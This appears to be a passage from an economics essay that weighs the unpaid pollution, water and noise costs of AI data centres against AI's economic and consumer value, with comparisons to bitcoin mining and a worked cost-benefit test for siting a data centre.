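| $47 billion to build | $9.1 billion | 14% | 9% |
| $34.6 billion to build | $7.1 billion | 18% | 12% |

The unpaid cost is probably somewhat smaller than the damage. If one more megawatt-hour costs $60 to supply, as in the earlier Iowa example, a price of $83 already covers $23 of the damage. The remaining $75 of damage is about 6% of the site's cost. Charging the full price for water would add at most another 0.25%.

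Buchanan's objection implies that chipmakers' market power could offset this unpaid cost. Since servers make up 60% of the site's cost, a markup of 14% of their price would exceed the pollution damage. But part of the high price of chips may reflect a shortage of factory capacity rather than a markup.

### How much less computing people would buy

The table shows how much less computing people would buy if Epoch's typical site had to pay for its pollution and passed on the whole cost.

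| Damage per MWh | Rise in cost | Cut if a 1% price rise reduces purchases by 0.5% | By 1% | By 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $39 (carbon at $50 a tonne) | 3.3% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| $98 (national average) | 8.2% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 14.5% |
| $152 (Iowa) | 12.7% | 5.8% | 11.3% | 21.2% |

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that a 1% rise in the price of language models reduces their use by just over 1% in the short run. Use would then fall by about 8% at the national average. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling every year. At that rate, an 8% cut would undo about six weeks of growth.

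The waste from this overproduction is much smaller than the total damage. For the typical site, about 8% of the computing is worth less than its full cost, and the shortfall averages half of the pollution damage that computing causes. The waste comes to about $26 million a year, compared with $695 million of total damage. Most of the damage comes from computing that would be worth doing even if buyers paid for the pollution.

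Using dirty power can waste much more. Suppose the site could halve its damage by paying $20 more per megawatt-hour for electricity from new, cleaner plants. It would spend an extra $142 million a year to prevent $347 million of damage, a net gain of about $206 million.

### Why bitcoin mining is different

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to add transactions to the currency's shared record, and the winners receive newly created coins. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 mining firms, which together had nearly half of the network's computing power. Electricity made up over 80% of their running costs, not counting wear on the machines, and they paid a median price of $45 per megawatt-hour. The report estimates that mining used about 138 terawatt-hours a year worldwide.

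Bitcoin miners earned about $17.2 billion in 2025, according to The Block's *2026 Bitcoin Mining Outlook* (2025), or roughly $125 per megawatt-hour of electricity they used. In Muller's data, American cryptocurrency sites use a fifth of data centres' electricity but cause a quarter of data centres' damage, which implies about $122 of damage per megawatt-hour.

| Per megawatt-hour | Typical AI site | Bitcoin mining |
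|---|---|---|
| Total cost (AI) or revenue (bitcoin) | $1,200 | $125 |
| Price of electricity | $83 | $45 |
| Pollution damage | $98 | $122 |
| Damage as a share of cost or revenue | 8% | 98% |

The bitcoin figures are rough because they combine worldwide revenue with damage from American sites. The Cambridge survey implies emissions of only 0.29 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which would cause $55 of climate damage at $190 a tonne, or $14 at $50 a tonne. But the survey relies on what miners report about their power, and buying existing hydropower does not necessarily reduce pollution. A preliminary update, reported in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, found that miners were using more power and getting a larger share of it from low-carbon sources. If they used 38% more than 138 terawatt-hours in 2025, their revenue was only about $90 per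 megawatt-hour.

Miners' revenue is also a poor measure of what more mining is worth. The number of new coins doesn't rise when more computers take part, so a new machine mostly wins coins that other miners would have won. The new machine makes the network harder to attack, but the miner's income doesn't measure that benefit. Users paid only about 1% of miners' revenue directly as transaction fees.

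Charging all bitcoin miners $122 per megawatt-hour for pollution would raise their cost per megawatt-hour from $125 to $247. If competition kept their total costs equal to their revenue and the price of bitcoin stayed the same, they could afford only about half as much electricity. A charge in the United States alone would move some of the mining abroad instead.

Bitcoin miners are already switching some of their power to AI. Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) reports that large mining companies expect to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year. An AI company can pay far more than a miner for the same grid connection.

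### Comparing the damage with AI's total benefits

Muller compares the damage from AI's pollution with what AI might add to American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The damage equals about 2.4% of the gain if AI adds 0.5% to GDP, and about 12% if AI adds only 0.1%.

These results are based on the assumption that AI uses 15% of data centres' electricity, which now looks too low. Using the 35% estimate from the section on pollution raises the damage from $3.7 billion to $8.6 billion. Ostrovsky puts AI's share of all American electricity use at a few per cent. If that share is 3%, the damage would be about $13.4 billion.

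| AI's electricity use | Damage a year | Share of gain if AI adds 0.1% to GDP | If it adds 0.5% | If it adds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of data-centre power | $3.7 billion | 12% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 35% of data-centre power | $8.6 billion | 28% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 3% of American electricity | $13.4 billion | 43% | 8.6% | 4.3% |

The damage is less than the gain in every case, but GDP does not subtract the cost of replacing worn-out computers. If AI adds $155 billion to GDP and its computers lose $100 billion of value in the same year, the net gain is $55 billion, and $8.6 billion of damage is 16% of that.

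Muller's comparison indicates that AI as a whole is probably worth its pollution, but it doesn't show that the last unit of AI is worth making. Suppose computing costs $1,200 for each megawatt-hour it uses, and the average buyer values that computing at $5,000. The last buyer values it at only $1,210, which is $10 more than its private cost. If the pollution does $98 of harm, society loses $88 on that purchase, however much the other purchases are worth.

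Muller's comparisons by state are less useful because the damage and the benefit can appear in different states, as when a server in North Dakota does work for a company in California. Nationally, the damage from all data centres equals about 5% of the output of the industry that hosts data and websites. In North Dakota, the damage is more than five times the industry's output there, while California produces 37% of the industry's national output and causes only 2% of the damage.

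### What users would need to be paid to give AI up

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them, so GDP leaves out much of their value. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that value in *What is Generative AI Worth?* by surveying about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. They then used the share who accepted each amount to estimate how much compensation people would need to give up the tools.

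The average value per user was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a later estimate of $183 billion for July 2026. The total rose because more people used AI, even though its value to the average user fell slightly.

A minority of users account for most of this value. The median in March was about $11 a month, and if every user valued AI at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion a year. The average may be too low, however, because 12% of people refused even $500 and it counts their value as no more than that.

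The choice was hypothetical, and people often want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. A New York Federal Reserve survey described in Liberty Street Economics found a similar gap for AI training at work. Workers without the training would give up an average of 11.4% of their salary to get it, while those who already had it wanted 24.2% more pay to go without it. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap.

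Some of the value may also come at other people's expense. A student may want a lot of money to give up AI while her classmates keep it, because their grades would improve relative to hers. She would lose less if everyone gave it up together, but the survey covers only giving it up alone.

The $183 billion is what users gain after paying any subscription fees, not the country's net gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't subtract the losses of companies that provide AI below cost, and they leave out companies' profits and wider effects such as lost expertise or faster scientific discovery.

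### Measured effects on work

Studies of particular jobs provide better evidence of what AI does than surveys of its value. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and less experienced workers gained most. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals with ChatGPT took 40% less time to finish writing tasks, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Both studies used AI far weaker than today's.

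The benefits also depend on the user. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model raised average performance. People who could get useful answers from it and check them improved most, and their earlier grades did not predict this.

A gain on one task may add little to the whole economy. If AI cuts costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, output rises by about 0.75%. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) explains that the economist Daron Acemoglu reasons this way, while also allowing for new tasks that AI may create. In 2024 he estimated a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, but he used studies of early models, so his estimate is probably too low for today's AI. These studies also measure average gains, so they are more useful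 for judging AI as a whole than for deciding how much of it to produce.

### Free services and the race to build

Revenue from AI understates its total benefit because free users gain from it without paying. But they will also use AI for things that are worth less than they cost to provide, so heavy use does not show that every use is worth its cost.

A short message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, according to Ostrovsky. At the typical AI site's total cost of $1,200 per megawatt-hour, a thousand such messages cost about 72 cents to provide and cause 6 cents of pollution damage. A user who pays nothing will keep sending messages until the next one isn't worth typing. The cost of service that users don't pay is therefore 12 times the pollution damage. Charging for each message might still cost more than it saved, because the amounts are so small. The problem is bigger for AI agents,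 which use far more computing, if subscribers pay a flat fee however much work the agents do.

Developers who build AI into their products usually pay for each unit of text. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* suggests that providers use this pricing to attract customers and grow, even if it means less profit now. A low introductory price can be worthwhile for society if people learn to use AI better. It can also lead developers to build products that will lose money when the price rises.

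Companies may also spend too much because they are racing one another. Suppose two companies each spend $4 billion on a new model, and the better model will earn $10 billion while the other earns nothing. Each company has an even chance of winning, so each can expect an average profit of $1 billion. But if the second company's entry makes the winning model worth only $1 billion more to society, most of the $4 billion it spent is wasted.

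Investment in AI is much larger than the cost of its pollution. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, or over $400 billion a year. In June, Epoch expected the capital spending of five big technology companies to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Much of the equipment they are buying will serve customers in later years, so the spending does not prove that companies are building too much. If they are, their investors will bear most of the loss, but the chips and labour could have produced something else.

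But companies can also invest too little, as Helbling argued about research. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept only about 3% of society's gains from major advances in the late twentieth century. Competition can lower prices and improve models. The evidence doesn't yet show whether the waste from racing is greater than these benefits.

### What AI does to other people

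AI can help or harm people who never use it, and these effects could easily be larger than the damage from its electricity. If every dollar spent on computing produces knowledge worth 10 cents to outsiders, such as published research, that benefit exceeds the 8 cents of pollution damage at the typical site.

Harm to outsiders can be just as large. Suppose somebody uses AI to write a thousand junk messages, and each takes its recipient five seconds to delete. If people's time is worth $30 an hour, the messages waste about $42 of it, while writing them causes only 6 cents of pollution damage. A higher electricity price would hardly discourage the sender, but could discourage a researcher who uses much more power to find a new drug.

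Lost jobs are harder to value. Suppose a company replaces a worker who costs $60,000 a year with computing that costs $50,000 and causes $4,100 of pollution damage. If the worker immediately finds another job where she produces as much, society gains $5,900 a year. If she is out of work for six months, the country loses $30,000 of output, which is about five years of that gain. The loss is smaller if she values the free time, and larger if she never again finds work that makes such good use of her skills.

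Faivre and Cen cite Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue for a tax on automation because laid-off workers spend less, and the companies that replace them ignore the lost sales at other businesses. Society loses if this drop in spending leaves shops and factories idle. The argument for a permanent tax is weaker if governments or central banks can restore spending in other ways.

Faivre and Cen also discuss writers and artists whose work companies use to train AI, often without consent or payment. Unpaid use of their work resembles the free water some farm districts receive, but training a model on a book doesn't leave less of the book for anyone else. The lasting harm to society arises if people create less because AI competes with them, which would leave readers and future models with less new work.

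Safety risks could outweigh all of these effects. At the $10 million per death in Muller's calculation, $8.6 billion of pollution damage is equivalent to 860 deaths a year. AI would offset that damage if it prevented as many American deaths through better medicine. A one-in-400,000 chance each year that AI kills everyone in the country amounts to about 850 expected deaths a year, without counting any harm abroad or to future generations. The economist Charles Jones argued in 2025 that it could be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce this kind of risk. That is over $300 billion, or about 36 times the pollution damage.

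Nobody has reliable estimates of all these benefits and harms, so it is unclear whether AI's total effect on outsiders is good or bad. Electricity prices cannot correct these effects, because a dangerous use of AI may take no more power than a harmless one. Faivre and Cen think any kind of tax may be a poor way to address some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Governments can address dangerous uses more directly with safety tests and legal liability.

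### A test for one project or use

To judge a project, compare what it adds with what people give up for it:

- **Value:** What would users pay for the extra computing if it were not free? Count the benefits and harms to other people separately.
- **Private cost:** What do the chips, buildings, power and staff cost? Add any public subsidy, and leave out taxes and pure profit, which are transfers.
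- **Missing costs:** What do the project's pollution, water use, grid connection and noise cost other people, beyond what the company pays?
- **Alternatives:** Could a smaller model, cleaner power or a different method do the job at a lower full cost?
- **Location:** How would these costs change at another site or time of day?

Local measurements matter because national averages don't show harms such as noise. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid report noise levels of 40 to 59 decibels in communities near data centres, compared with a World Health Organization guideline of 45 decibels for road traffic at night. A data centre far from homes could make the same noise without disturbing anyone.

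Suppose a company wants to build an AI data centre that would use 700,000 megawatt-hours a year. Users would pay an average of $1,300 for the computing done with each megawatt-hour. The company can choose between two sites, and at the one with dirtier electricity it can also pay extra for new clean power.

| Option, per megawatt-hour | Private cost | Company's gain | Missing costs | Society's gain |
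|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirtier site, grid power | $1,200 | $100 | $155 | −$55 |
| Dirtier site, new clean power | $1,245 | $55 | $45 | $10 |
| Cleaner site, grid power | $1,220 | $80 | $60 | $20 |

If nobody charges for the missing costs, the company will choose the dirtier site with grid power, and society will lose $38.5 million a year, whereas it would gain $14 million at the cleaner site. If the computing also gave outsiders a benefit worth $130 per megawatt-hour, all three options would be worthwhile, but the cleaner site would still be best. If it harmed outsiders by the same amount instead, none would be worthwhile.

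The same test applies to the size of the project. Suppose users would pay only $1,230 per megawatt-hour for the last third of the computing. At the cleaner site, the company would gain $10 on each of those megawatt-hours, but society would lose $50. Building only the first two thirds would raise society's gain from $14 million to about $26 million a year.
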